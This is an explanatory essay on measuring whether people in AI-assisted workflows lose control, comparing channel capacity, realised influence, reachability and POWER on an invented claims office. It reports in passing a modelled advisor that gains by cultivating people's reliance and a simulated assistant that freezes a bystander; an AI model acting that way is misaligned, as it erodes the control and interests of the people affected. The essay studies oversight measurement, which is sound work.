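# Measuring Loss of Human Control in Deployed AI Systems from Workflow Logs

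## Control in a workflow and what its log records

Many organisations now do part of their work through AI systems. An insurer's system may read a claim and recommend paying or refusing it, or a hospital's system may mark a scan as suspicious. An employee then accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. The software that carries each case from one step to the next records what the system recommended, what the employee did, when each happened, and how the case ended. Organisations keep these logs for audits and for tracing faults. Some researchers hope to use them to tell whether the people in a workflow are losing control of what it produces, which is harder.

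The worry behind this is mostly about slow change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over economies, states and cultures without any AI system seizing power. The paper says these systems serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work. AI that does the work more cheaply weakens both the steering and the dependence on people. Each firm or ministry hands over one more task to keep up with its rivals, and people lose influence through the combined effect of transfers that don't look alarming individually. This loss could even coincide with fast economic growth, in which case the usual statistics would not reveal it.

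Kulveit and colleagues therefore want people to measure the process, and suggest tracking measures such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of unsupervised AI spending. They acknowledge that many of the systems in question have no outside reference point to measure against, and that there is no settled way to distinguish AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like theirs, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A measurement in one workplace doesn't need that assumption, but it also proves much less, because a log can at best record the deliberate kind of steering and provides little evidence of how far an employer still depends on its staff.

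The amount of AI people use does not measure how much control they have lost. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a world in which everyone uses AI to write all of their code. Those programmers may be getting more of what they want built than ever before. Adoption would be 100% in that case, but also in one where nobody understands or can change what the software does.

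A modest formal role for the AI does not guarantee that people keep control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only give advice, which the person is always free to ignore. Reliance is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and the AI's messages can increase it. If the person has a fallback that does not depend on the messages, and the AI can recommend anything the person could do, then more reliance can lower the person's power but not raise it, on a broad class of measures. An advisor rewarded for approval in each round may gain by cultivating reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the highest-scoring advisor cultivates reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. These results come from a model, and how quickly real employees come to rely on advice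 is an empirical question. But they are a reason to measure repeatedly, because a check on the day of deployment would miss later growth in reliance.

### Three questions about control

The word "control" can refer to three different things. An *option metric* measures what people could bring about if they chose to, whether or not they do. An *influence metric* measures how much people's actual choices, or an AI's advice, change what happens. *Attainment* is the probability that a person who pursues a given goal achieves it.

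The answers can differ even at a single desk. Suppose an AI's recommendation takes effect unless the officer at the desk presses a working button to reverse it, and over 100 cases she never presses it. She had the option to reverse any of those recommendations. But her choices changed nothing, because the outcomes would have been the same if no one had been at the desk. If she agreed with the AI each time, she also got what she wanted in every case. Now suppose she has two buttons, "approve" and "deny", which decide the case directly, but a technician has crossed the wires behind them. She can still produce either outcome, and every press decides a case, but until she notices the fault she gets the opposite of what she wants every time.

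The crossed wires come from a general result in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026). The paper compares an interface that gives the user the intended outcome 90% of the time with a copy in which the two outcomes are swapped. Someone who watches the outcomes can infer the user's goal equally well from either interface, but in the copy the user never achieves it.

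Political theorists met the same difficulty long before AI. *power and luck* (2012), an essay on rational-choice theories of power, discusses Brian Barry's proposal to distinguish power, the ability to change outcomes in the direction one wants, from luck, which is wanting what was going to happen anyway. In a committee of three that decides by majority, if two members vote by tossing coins, the third member's vote decides the outcome only when they split, which happens half the time. She still gets her way three times in four, because in another quarter of votes she is lucky and the other two both happen to agree with her.

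*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) relates this to the options a member has. With the other votes fixed, her menu is the set of outcomes she can choose between. It holds both outcomes if her vote is decisive and one if it is not, so its average size is 1 plus the probability of being decisive, or 1.5 on this committee. If her colleagues always vote as she does, her success rises to 100% but her menu shrinks to one outcome, even though the committee's rules are the same. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) makes the general point that success and decisiveness depend on how people vote as well as on the voting rule. In a workflow, therefore, neither a written right to override nor a satisfied workforce is enough to establish how much control anyone has.

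### Bits, policies and causes

Several of the proposed measures come from information theory, which counts uncertainty in bits. *Entropy* is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

*Mutual information* is the part of that uncertainty that disappears, on average, when one learns something else:

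I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains once X is known. Suppose X is the position of a switch that is up half the time, and Y is whether a lamp is on. If the lamp always follows the switch, their mutual information is 1 bit. If it follows the switch three times in four, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.19 bits. If the lamp is independent of the switch, the mutual information is 0. If the lamp always does the opposite of the switch, as in the crossed-wires example, the mutual information is also 1 bit, because it measures only dependence, regardless of whether anyone wants the result.

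In the theory of decisions over time, a *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, detailed enough to give the probabilities of each action's possible results. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For an insurance officer, the state might be "small damage claim, AI recommends denial", and the policy in that state might be to override the recommendation 3 times in 10 and accept it the other 7. A log shows the policy that officers followed, but some measures of control depend on policies they could have followed instead. One is *channel capacity*, also called *empowerment* in this literature, which is the largest mutual information that any way of acting could create between a person's actions and later outcomes. *Realised influence* is the mutual information under the behaviour that actually occurred.

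Each of these quantities describes causation only if the probabilities in it are causal. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* explains the standard example: stained fingers help to predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but cleaning the fingers would not change anyone's risk. Statisticians write P(Y|X) for the probability of Y after *seeing* X, and P(Y|do(X)) for the probability of Y after *setting* X. Judea Pearl, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), places these on the first two levels of a hierarchy. The third level contains counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently.

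In an AI-assisted office, an officer's clicks can match every outcome without affecting any of them. Suppose the AI recommends approval in half of 1,000 cases and denial in the other half, the recommendation takes effect whatever the officer clicks, and the officer always clicks the recommended option. Click and outcome agree in all 1,000 cases, so their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common outcomes. If the officer instead chose by coin toss, click and outcome would agree in about 500 cases and the mutual information would fall to roughly zero, because the click never affected the outcome. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, allow channel capacity to be calculated from observed data only where one can rule out a common cause of action and outcome, and any influence of the outcome on the action. This condition is hard to meet for this kind of log,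 because an AI recommendation that officers read and that also drives the outcome is a common cause.

### What the log holds and what it leaves out

A typical log entry records the case, the AI's recommendation, the human action, the time and the outcome. One entry might read: claim 417; AI recommends denial; officer 12 approves the claim; 10:42 on 3 March; claim paid. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, as in this entry.

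Real logs often record less than this. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) surveys more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and finds none that covers the model, the business rules, the links between systems and the human intervention together. The closest, a format for policy decisions already used at production scale, has no record of human overrides. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, and requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months, but it does not specify a data model. The paper proposes one in which an override entry holds the original output, the human's replacement, who made it, when, and why. If the officer accepts the recommendation, the only mandatory value in that entry is one showing that no override occurred.

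What an analyst can count depends on the log's format. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) warns that when an officer edits an AI's draft denial letter, rewording it and changing the denial to an approval produce records with the same structure unless a flag marks whether the underlying decision was kept. Without that flag, a count of edits includes both wording changes and reversed decisions. The outcome field can also become outdated, because a case can change after the officer closes it. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a log in which every event, including a human sign-off, links to the earlier events it depends on. An analyst can follow these links from a payment, or a later reversal, back to the decision behind it. If the payment system keeps a separate log, the analyst may not be able to see what happened after the officer signed off.

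Even a complete log omits most of the information needed to answer the three questions. The most serious omission is the *unaided decision*, which is what the officer would have decided without seeing the recommendation. An officer who accepts a recommended denial may have reached the same view independently, or may have been inclined to approve and changed their mind because of the recommendation. Only the second case is *deference*, but the log entry is the same in both.

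The log also has no record of options that nobody tried. If no officer has ever approved a claim that the AI marked as fraudulent, the log contains no evidence on whether the payment system would honour or block such an approval. This violates the *overlap* condition, also called positivity, which requires each action being compared to have occurred often enough in similar cases.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a monitor for deployed systems that needs two averages from interaction logs. The first is how often people achieve the goal they pursue, and the second is how many goals an interaction satisfies, intended or not. The first average requires a label for the person's goal in each interaction, and a claims log has no such field. The officer who approved claim 417 may have wanted to help a deserving customer or to clear the queue. A written rationale helps somewhat, but people tend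 to give reasons that would satisfy an auditor.

Finally, the log misses work done outside the workflow system. An officer may paste a claim into a private chatbot before deciding, and the log will show a purely human decision. For this reason, *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026), which sets out what a workflow record should contain, recommends adding evidence from employees themselves. It also recommends documenting the process that the AI replaced or changed. This provides a *baseline*, the earlier period, reference system or no-AI condition against which one measures a loss. Many offices switch on the AI and the detailed logging at the same time, so they have no baseline.

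### A claims office in three periods

The following invented example is small enough to compare the measures by hand. A claims office handles 1,000 claims per period. An AI system recommends approving 500 and denying 500, and an officer then accepts or overrides each recommendation. The officer overrides as many approval recommendations as denial recommendations.

The officers override 20% of the AI's recommendations in period A and 4% in period B, and every override stands in both periods. In period C they override 20% again, but an automated check runs after they have finished and reverts a random half of their overrides to what the AI recommended.

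| Period | Officers override | Overrides that stand | Claims approved in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 500 |
| C | 200 | 100 | about 500 |

The totals in the last column don't distinguish the periods, because the office approves about half of its claims in all of them. The override rate sets period B apart but is the same in A and C. Any log that ends at the officer's click would also set B apart and show no difference between A and C.

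Either B or C could be considered a loss of control relative to A, depending on the measure. In C, officers have lost some of their power to change results, because they disagree with the AI as often as in A but half of their disagreements have no effect. In B, every override still takes effect, but officers change the result of only 40 claims, compared with 100 in C. B is therefore more worrying if the measure is how many results officers change. Whether that worry is justified depends on why there were 160 fewer overrides in B than in A. The AI may have improved, leaving less to correct, or the officers may have stopped reading the files. The log's five fields are consistent with both explanations.

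## Channel capacity: how much people's actions can change outcomes

Officers in periods A and C of the claims office behave in the same way, but their clicks don't have the same power. Channel capacity measures that power. Communication engineers use the term for the most information a noisy line can carry, and in 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv applied it to action in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*. They were thinking about animals and robots. Sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options, and they wanted one quantity to cover such cases. Their idea was to treat acting on the world as sending a message through it, and to calculate how much of the message the agent could later read back from its own sensors:

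E = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Aₜ is the action at time t, and the list before the semicolon is a sequence of n actions. Sₜ₊ₙ is the state that the agent senses after the last action. I is the mutual information between the sequence and that state, in bits. The maximum is taken over every probability distribution p(a) over action sequences, including distributions that nobody would adopt. The probabilities p(s|a) of each state given each sequence stay fixed, and information theorists call them the *channel*. If every sequence has the same results, E is 0. If the agent can reliably bring about any one of N distinguishable states, E is log₂ N, so two states give 1 bit and eight give 3.

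Taking the maximum makes this an option metric. Mutual information depends on how often people take each action and on what each action does. Maximising over p(a) removes the first dependence, so capacity is a property of the channel alone. Klyubin and colleagues write that it quantifies what an agent "can potentially do, not what it actually does". *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) adds that the distribution achieving the maximum is only a device for measuring the channel, not a recommendation, and that even a robot built to seek empowerment would not act that way.

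The original definition also restricts S to what the agent perceives. If you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire but never perceive the result, that control doesn't count, even if a neurosurgeon knows you have it. In the claims office, this restriction would hide the loss of control. The automated check in period C runs after the officers have finished, so their screens still show every override as they entered it, and the capacity from click to screen is a full bit. An analyst looking for loss of control should therefore take S to be the final outcome in the payment system, whether or not the officer sees it.

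### Realised influence, and people who react to events

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that realised influence cannot exceed capacity, because capacity is the maximum influence across all possible behaviour, including people's actual behaviour. They also compared the two in 1,000 random simulated environments of 50 states each, where simulated users chose among eight actions to reach one of five goals. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits and realised influence 0.497, but the state with the highest capacity also had the highest realised influence in only 57.8% of the environments. Monitors built on the two measures would therefore often pick different situations as best.

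A person can have low realised influence whether or not they control outcomes. An officer who approves every claim, whatever the AI recommends, and whose approvals all stand, determines every outcome. Her realised influence is still zero because her action never varies, and mutual information is zero when one variable is constant. An officer whose clicks have no effect also has zero realised influence. Channel capacity distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 bit for the first officer and 0 bits for the second.

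Both quantities must be modified when people respond to what they see. Klyubin and colleagues assume an *open-loop* agent, one that chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. Claims officers read a recommendation before they act, so information also flows from the world to them. Ordinary mutual information doesn't distinguish the two directions. In the earlier office, the officer always clicks the recommended option and the click has no effect. The mutual information between her clicks and the case histories is still 1 bit per case, all of which went from the screen to her.

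*Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990 and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use in their version of empowerment, measures only the flow from actions to later states:

I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

Each term is the information that the actions so far provide about the next state, beyond what the earlier states provide. In the office with the ineffective click, the recommendation is one of those earlier states. Once an analyst knows it, the click adds no information about the outcome, so every term is zero. If the log didn't include the recommendation, the click would perfectly predict the outcome, and the directed information would be 1 bit again. Massey's measure accounts for the order of events, but it can't correct for an unrecorded common cause.

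Closed-loop capacity is the maximum over all behaviour in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. It is never lower than open-loop capacity, because a person may always ignore what has happened. Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that the difference would be small in most scenarios, but in a claims office it can equal the entire closed-loop capacity. Suppose an officer has two buttons, "accept" and "override", and must press one before the recommendation appears. Either button leads to approval half the time, so her capacity to affect the final decision is 0 bits. If she can read the recommendation first, her capacity is 1 bit, even though the buttons work the same way. Hiding or delaying information can therefore remove control without changing anyone's formal powers.

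### Calculating capacity for the claims office

In periods A and B, when the AI recommends a denial, accepting the recommendation always leads to a denial and overriding it always leads to an approval. The officer can reliably produce either outcome, so capacity given the recommendation is log₂ 2, or 1 bit per claim. The same holds when the AI recommends approval. The fall in overrides from 20% to 4% doesn't change capacity, because it changes how often officers take each action without changing what the action does.

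Period C has a noisy channel. Accepting a recommended denial still always produces a denial, but an override now has only a 50% chance of producing an approval, so the mix of actions that carries the most information is no longer obvious. In 1972, Blahut and Arimoto each published an algorithm for finding this mix, which is now the standard method for any channel with known probabilities. For period C, the algorithm runs as follows.

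1. Start with a guess about how often the officer takes each action, such as half and half. With that guess, the office denies 75% of these claims and approves 25%.
2. Score each action by how much its results differ from this overall mix: d(a) = Σ p(y|a) log₂ [p(y|a) / p(y)]. Accepting scores log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415. Overriding scores 0.208.
3. Multiply each action's frequency by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale so that the frequencies add up to 1. Accepting rises to 53.6% and overriding falls to 46.4%.
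4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new frequencies until the estimate of capacity stops changing.

That estimate is the average score, weighted by frequency. It starts at 0.311 bits, rises to 0.317 after one update and approaches 0.322. The true capacity always lies between this average and the highest single score, so the gap between them bounds the remaining error. The frequencies settle at 60% accepting and 40% overriding. Both actions then have the same score, log₂(1.25) or about 0.32 bits, and no other frequencies give a higher average. A direct calculation gives the same answer. With 40% overrides, the office approves 20% of these claims, so the outcome entropy is 0.722 bits. The even odds of approval after an override account for 0.4 bits of that, which leaves 0.322.

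The starting guess must give every action a positive probability because, as Salge and colleagues note, the algorithm cannot turn a probability of zero into a positive one. If nobody in an office had ever used the override button, an analyst who started from the logged frequencies would get a capacity of zero, even if the button worked perfectly.

Realised influence is calculated from the same channels and the observed override rates. All figures below are in bits per claim, conditional on the recommendation.

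| Period | Officers override | Capacity | Realised influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 0.72 |
| B | 4% | 1 | 0.24 |
| C | 20% | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Realised influence falls by about two thirds in both B and C, but capacity falls only in C. Together, the two measures show that officers in B kept their options but used them less, while officers in C lost some of their options. Realised influence alone can't distinguish these cases.

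The check in period C cancels half of the overrides but reduces capacity by 68%. Capacity isn't proportional to the number of successful overrides, because cancelling some of them also makes a denial less informative. A denied claim in period A means that the officer wanted a denial, but in period C she may have tried to approve the claim and failed. Reporting the change as "a 68% loss of control" would mislead most readers, even though the number is correct.

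### A loss relative to another assistant

Measuring a loss of capacity requires a baseline. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2026) study how an AI assistant that helps one person affects a bystander. At each step of an episode, they estimate the bystander's empowerment, which is how much information the bystander's actions carry about later states. They then add up these estimates, giving less weight to later steps. The loss is the total under a reference assistant minus the total under the trained assistant. A positive result means the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

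Their experiments use a five-by-five grid where a simulated user and a simulated bystander each walk towards a goal. When either reaches their goal, it reappears elsewhere. Boxes and walls block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither version's training took the bystander into account. The experiments used 400 generated layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and measured how many left the bystander worse off.

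| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the range from 27% to 96% shows that the loss depends on the assistant's objective. To explain the last row, Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The other assistant's score is already calculated for a bystander who moves at random, so freezing the bystander doesn't raise it.

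The percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because the layout generator is designed to start the user in a spot where boxes can trap them. The rates also vary between sets of layouts. In a separate set of 110 where the agents had to collect a key first, the empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 (96%), compared with 27–56% in the main experiment. The definition of disempowerment also counts any positive difference, however small. If it was applied as written, an assistant with no systematic effect could still meet it by chance in up to half of the layouts, which makes the rates near 50% hard to interpret but doesn't explain the 96%.

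The measured loss also depends on the reference. Yang and colleagues call theirs "no assistance", but it is an assistant that acts at random. In one of their layouts, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner by a box, and the trained assistant never moves the box because doing so wouldn't help the user. The random assistant sometimes does move it, so the bystander has less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the random one, and this counts as a loss. Compared with having no assistant at all, the loss would have been zero, because the bystander would have stayed in the corner anyway. A claims office similarly has to choose whether to compare its AI with last year's AI or with officers working alone.

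The paper's published algorithm also estimates a different quantity from the one the paper defines. The paper defines realised influence, which it calls "effective empowerment", under the behaviour of the simulated people, who follow a route planner. The algorithm instead tries each of an agent's possible first actions equally often, moves everyone at random for the rest of a three-step window, and computes the information between the first action and the agent's final square. The planners' choices affect which situations arise but not how each one is scored. The estimate is therefore closer to an option metric, but it lacks the maximisation that would make it a capacity. The random moves also exclude the trained assistant's own responses from the window, though the definition was meant to include them. Nobody has yet run this comparison with real people.

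### Unlabelled buttons

A remote control with 16 unlabeled buttons, each of which reliably puts a building's systems into a different setting, has a capacity of log₂ 16, or 4 bits, from button to setting. Adding labels wouldn't change that capacity, but without them a person using the remote for the first time can get the setting they want only by luck. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) gives a similar example with a keyboard. Randomly rearranging the keys leaves the information from keypress to character unchanged, because each key still produces exactly one character.

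One reply is that the calculation should include what the person doesn't know. Salge and colleagues report a proof that ignorance of the situation can lower capacity but never raise it. If the situation includes how the remote is wired, and every wiring is equally likely, then each button is equally likely to produce each setting, and capacity is zero. Capacity recovers as the person presses buttons and sees what happens, if the wiring stays the same. I find this reply convincing as theory, and it gives a sensible distinction between an interface that is confusing for a week and one that changes every morning.

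In practice, it requires an analyst to know what each officer understood about the system at the time, which a log of clicks doesn't record.

Reddy and colleagues instead add a second term to the score. They assume that people give more consistent commands through an interface they find intuitive, so the new term measures the information that flows from the situation to the command. Across 540,000 recorded examples of people typing, steering simulated robots and playing video games, the combined score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with how well users did at their tasks. This is useful evidence for keyboards and eye trackers, but the added term would be misleading in an AI-assisted office. The situation there includes the AI's recommendation, so an officer who copies every recommendation is perfectly consistent. If her clicks had no effect, she would still score 1 bit, all of it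 from the new term, which is the same score as the officers in period A, who decide every case.

Heitzig and Potham in effect concede the objection in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They argue that channel capacity assumes a fully rational person, and they prefer a measure based on attaining goals, which falls when people are less able to work out what to do.

### Options that nobody uses

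An override button counts fully toward channel capacity even if no officer ever presses it. Defenders regard this as the point of the measure. Salge and colleagues open their introduction to empowerment by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and most people would say yes even with no bottle to open. Likewise, an officer doesn't lose the ability to disagree with a good AI system by agreeing with it for a year.

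The objection is stronger when something other than agreement keeps the officer from pressing the button, such as having only 20 seconds per file or a manager who questions every override. A defender can include this obstacle in the calculation. Engineers routinely compute capacity under a limit on signal power, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does so for empowerment. The equivalent in a claims office is a limit on how many overrides an officer can make. If the workload in period B leaves time to justify overrides on at most 4% of claims, the capacity under that limit is 0.24 bits instead of 1. If the officers could have overridden more claims but saw no need, the capacity remains 1 bit. The log is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires information about the workload from another source.

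### Time horizons and outcome categories

Capacity also depends on when the outcome is read. In one of Klyubin and colleagues' experiments, an agent moved around a grid and sensed the rough direction of a signal, with 16 possible readings. Near the source, four moves were enough to produce any reading, which gave the maximum of 4 bits. From 20 squares away, four moves changed the direction too little to produce every reading, and the best set of moves they found gave 2.8 bits. When they allowed longer jumps, capacity was 4 bits everywhere they tested. In period C of the claims office, capacity is 1 bit if an analyst reads the outcome before the automated check runs, and 0.32 bits if the analyst reads it the next day.

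Total capacity also tends to grow with the length of the window, because longer windows contain more actions. An office with a working override has a capacity of up to 1,000 bits over 1,000 claims and up to 2,000 bits over 2,000 claims. Dividing by the number of claims prevents an office from appearing to gain control just because it handles more claims.

Capacity depends just as much on how outcomes are categorized. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or right hand. The two actions have the same outcome if only the visible page counts, but different outcomes if the feeling of the hand moving counts too. Suppose that claims officers can also choose among eight letter templates. Counting the letter as part of the outcome raises capacity in period A from 1 bit to 4. If the AI then took over every decision and left the officers only the choice of letter, their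 capacity would still be 3 bits, three times the original figure, even though few claimants care which template is used. Merging categories cannot raise capacity, but it can hide a loss by combining outcomes that people would want to tell apart.

Defenders answer that these choices belong in the definition. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* uses a "sensor" that selects which parts of the outcome count, because an agent need not care about all of it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats capacity as a property of an agent and its environment at a given time horizon and resolution. On this view, a statement that the officers have 1 bit must also specify the outcome and the time horizon, as in "1 bit per claim over approval or denial, as paid 30 days later." Specifying these makes a measurement reproducible, but an analyst who chooses the categories after seeing the data can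 still make a loss appear or disappear. The office would need to fix the outcome categories and the time horizon before comparing periods.

Even then, the mathematics doesn't determine which categories to use. Oberman compares several measures of power and keeps empowerment only as a sanity check, because it doesn't depend on what the person wants. A loss in bits therefore doesn't show what they can still attain.

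## Reachability and attainment: which outcomes people can still bring about

Control can also be described by a list of outcomes instead of a number of bits. The *reachable set* contains the outcomes a person can bring about from the present situation. For an officer with a working override button, these are approval and denial. If the button breaks, the set for a claim with a recommended denial contains only denial.

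A plain list can't express that some outcomes are possible but uncertain. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore use a graded version. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all policies. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, lowers the score of slow routes. If γ is 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

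The paper is about robots that do needless damage on the way to a goal. One could penalise a robot for making a baseline state hard to get back to, using 1 − R. But the penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so a robot that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues solve this with *relative reachability*, which averages the losses over all states:

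d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Here s is the present state, s′ is the baseline, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state y. Because of the zero in the formula, states that have become easier to reach don't offset those that have become harder to reach.

The same formula applies to the claims office if the policies are the officer's and the states are the final outcomes. For a claim with a recommended denial, the reachability of denial is 1 in every period, but the reachability of approval falls from 1 in period A to 0.5 in period C. The average loss across the two outcomes is (0.5 + 0)/2, or 0.25. A count of reachable outcomes would not show this loss, because both outcomes remain reachable in all three periods.

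Reachability depends on whose policies the maximum is taken over. Yang and colleagues object that reachability measures can show no change when a person loses influence, because other agents may keep the same states accessible. For example, an office in which the AI decides everything still approves some claims and denies others, so both outcomes remain reachable. Restricting the maximum to the officer's own policies answers only part of this objection, because R is the probability of an outcome when the person tries for it, without subtracting the probability that it would have happened anyway. If the payment system decided each claim by a coin toss, whatever the officers did, each outcome would have a reachability of 0.5 even though the officers' channel capacity would be zero.

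The baseline can also distort the result. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot in a sushi restaurant whose baseline is the state of the room when the robot started. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the robot has a reason to take the dish off the conveyor belt before a customer gets it. Similarly, an office that compares itself with last year would count a new law excluding some claims from cover as a loss of control to the AI. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing in its latest step. That suits a robot that needs feedback on each action, but an office watching for slow change needs a baseline far enough back for small losses to add up.

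### How well a person could do across many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward for each state and average over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − r(s)]

V(s) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect from state s onwards, r(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over goals. The formula subtracts r(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

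In the paper's main example, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can choose between two lasting outcomes has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

An officer has the same choice between two outcomes in periods A and B, so her POWER is 2/3 in both. In period C, for a claim with a recommended denial, she gains from overriding only if she prefers approval, and the automated check halves that gain. Her POWER is then 7/12, midway between 2/3 and the 1/2 she would have with no choice. A check that cancels half of the overrides therefore removes half of the choice's value, which is easier to explain to a manager than a 68% fall in capacity.

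This number depends on the assumed goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if the dead end is the only rewarded state, it has the highest POWER. Likewise, an analyst who assumed that officers want only what the AI recommends would find no loss in period C.

### Options that are nearly the same

Economists who study freedom of choice met the problem of counting options decades ago. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus of options by how much freedom they give, and began with three conditions:

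- All menus with a single option give the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- Adding a second option to a single-option menu increases freedom.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

The only ranking that satisfies all three conditions ranks menus by their number of options. Foster (2010) gives a short proof in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*. The first and third conditions let you exchange one option for another without changing the amount of freedom, so any two menus of the same size must rank equally. A larger menu must rank above a smaller one because it contains a menu of the smaller size plus extra options, and each extra option adds freedom.

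Pattanaik and Xu thought this result was naive and concluded that something was wrong with the conditions. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) retells their example. A person who can travel only by train has as much freedom as one who can travel only in a blue car, since neither has a choice. If both are then given a red car as well, the third condition implies that they still have equal freedom, although the first can now choose between a train and a car and the second only between two colours of car.

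Pattanaik and Xu blamed the third condition, but Foster finds that the first is mostly responsible. Even with the other two weakened to versions that hardly anyone would dispute, the only rankings left are counts, some of which stop rising once a menu reaches a certain size.

The letter templates in the claims office raise the same problem. Officers choose between two decisions and among eight templates, so they can bring about 16 outcomes per claim. If the AI took over the decisions and the office added 12 templates, officers would choose only the template, yet the count would rise to 20.

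In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed fixing this by grouping similar options and counting the groups, but their method ignores how different the groups are. As van Hees notes, under this measure a choice between a blue train and a red bus gives as much freedom as one between a blue train and a glass of red wine.

van Hees tried to use degrees of difference instead and ran into contradictions. Suppose an officer can offer settlements of €1,000, €2,000, €3,000 or €4,000, and that a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest option already on the menu. A menu with only €1,000 and one with only €4,000 start out equal. Add €3,000 to both, and the first menu moves ahead because €3,000 is further from €1,000. Then add €2,000, which is €1,000 from the nearest option on either menu, so the first menu stays ahead. It now holds €1,000, €2,000 and €3,000, and the other holds €2,000,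 €3,000 and €4,000. But if you add €2,000 before €3,000, you end up with the same two menus in the opposite order. No ranking can satisfy both. Measuring the distance to the furthest option instead leads to a similar contradiction.

Other economists brought in preferences. In one approach that Foster reviews, a menu gives at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might turn out to have. A second car of another colour adds no freedom unless the person might care about the colour. This approach leaves many pairs of menus unranked, because different preferences favour different menus. Kenneth Arrow's 1995 version ranks every pair by giving each preference a probability and averaging the value of the best option, which is essentially what POWER does. All of these repairs need a judgement about which differences matter to people,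 and logs don't contain that judgement.

### Paths that nobody has taken

Before an analyst can assess the reachable outcomes, she has to find out which ones the workflow allows. *Process mining* is a family of methods for reconstructing a workflow from its log. Its basic unit is the *trace*, the sequence of steps in one case. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions (Extended version)* (2019) gives a small abstract log of ten traces. In a claims office, it could look like this:

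- Five claims: check documents, assess damage, pay.
- Three claims: assess damage, check documents, refuse.
- Two claims: check documents, assess damage, refuse.

The simplest reconstruction draws an arrow from one step to another whenever the second directly followed the first in some trace, and then treats every route along the arrows as possible. These routes include checking the documents and then refusing without assessing the damage, although no claim went that way. They don't include assessing the damage, checking the documents and then paying, because no payment came directly after a document check. Another algorithm might infer from the log that the assessment and the document check can happen in either order and that payment or refusal follows both. It would allow paying right after the document check if the damage had already been assessed, and exclude refusing without an assessment.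 Both reconstructions fit all ten traces, but they give different reachable sets.

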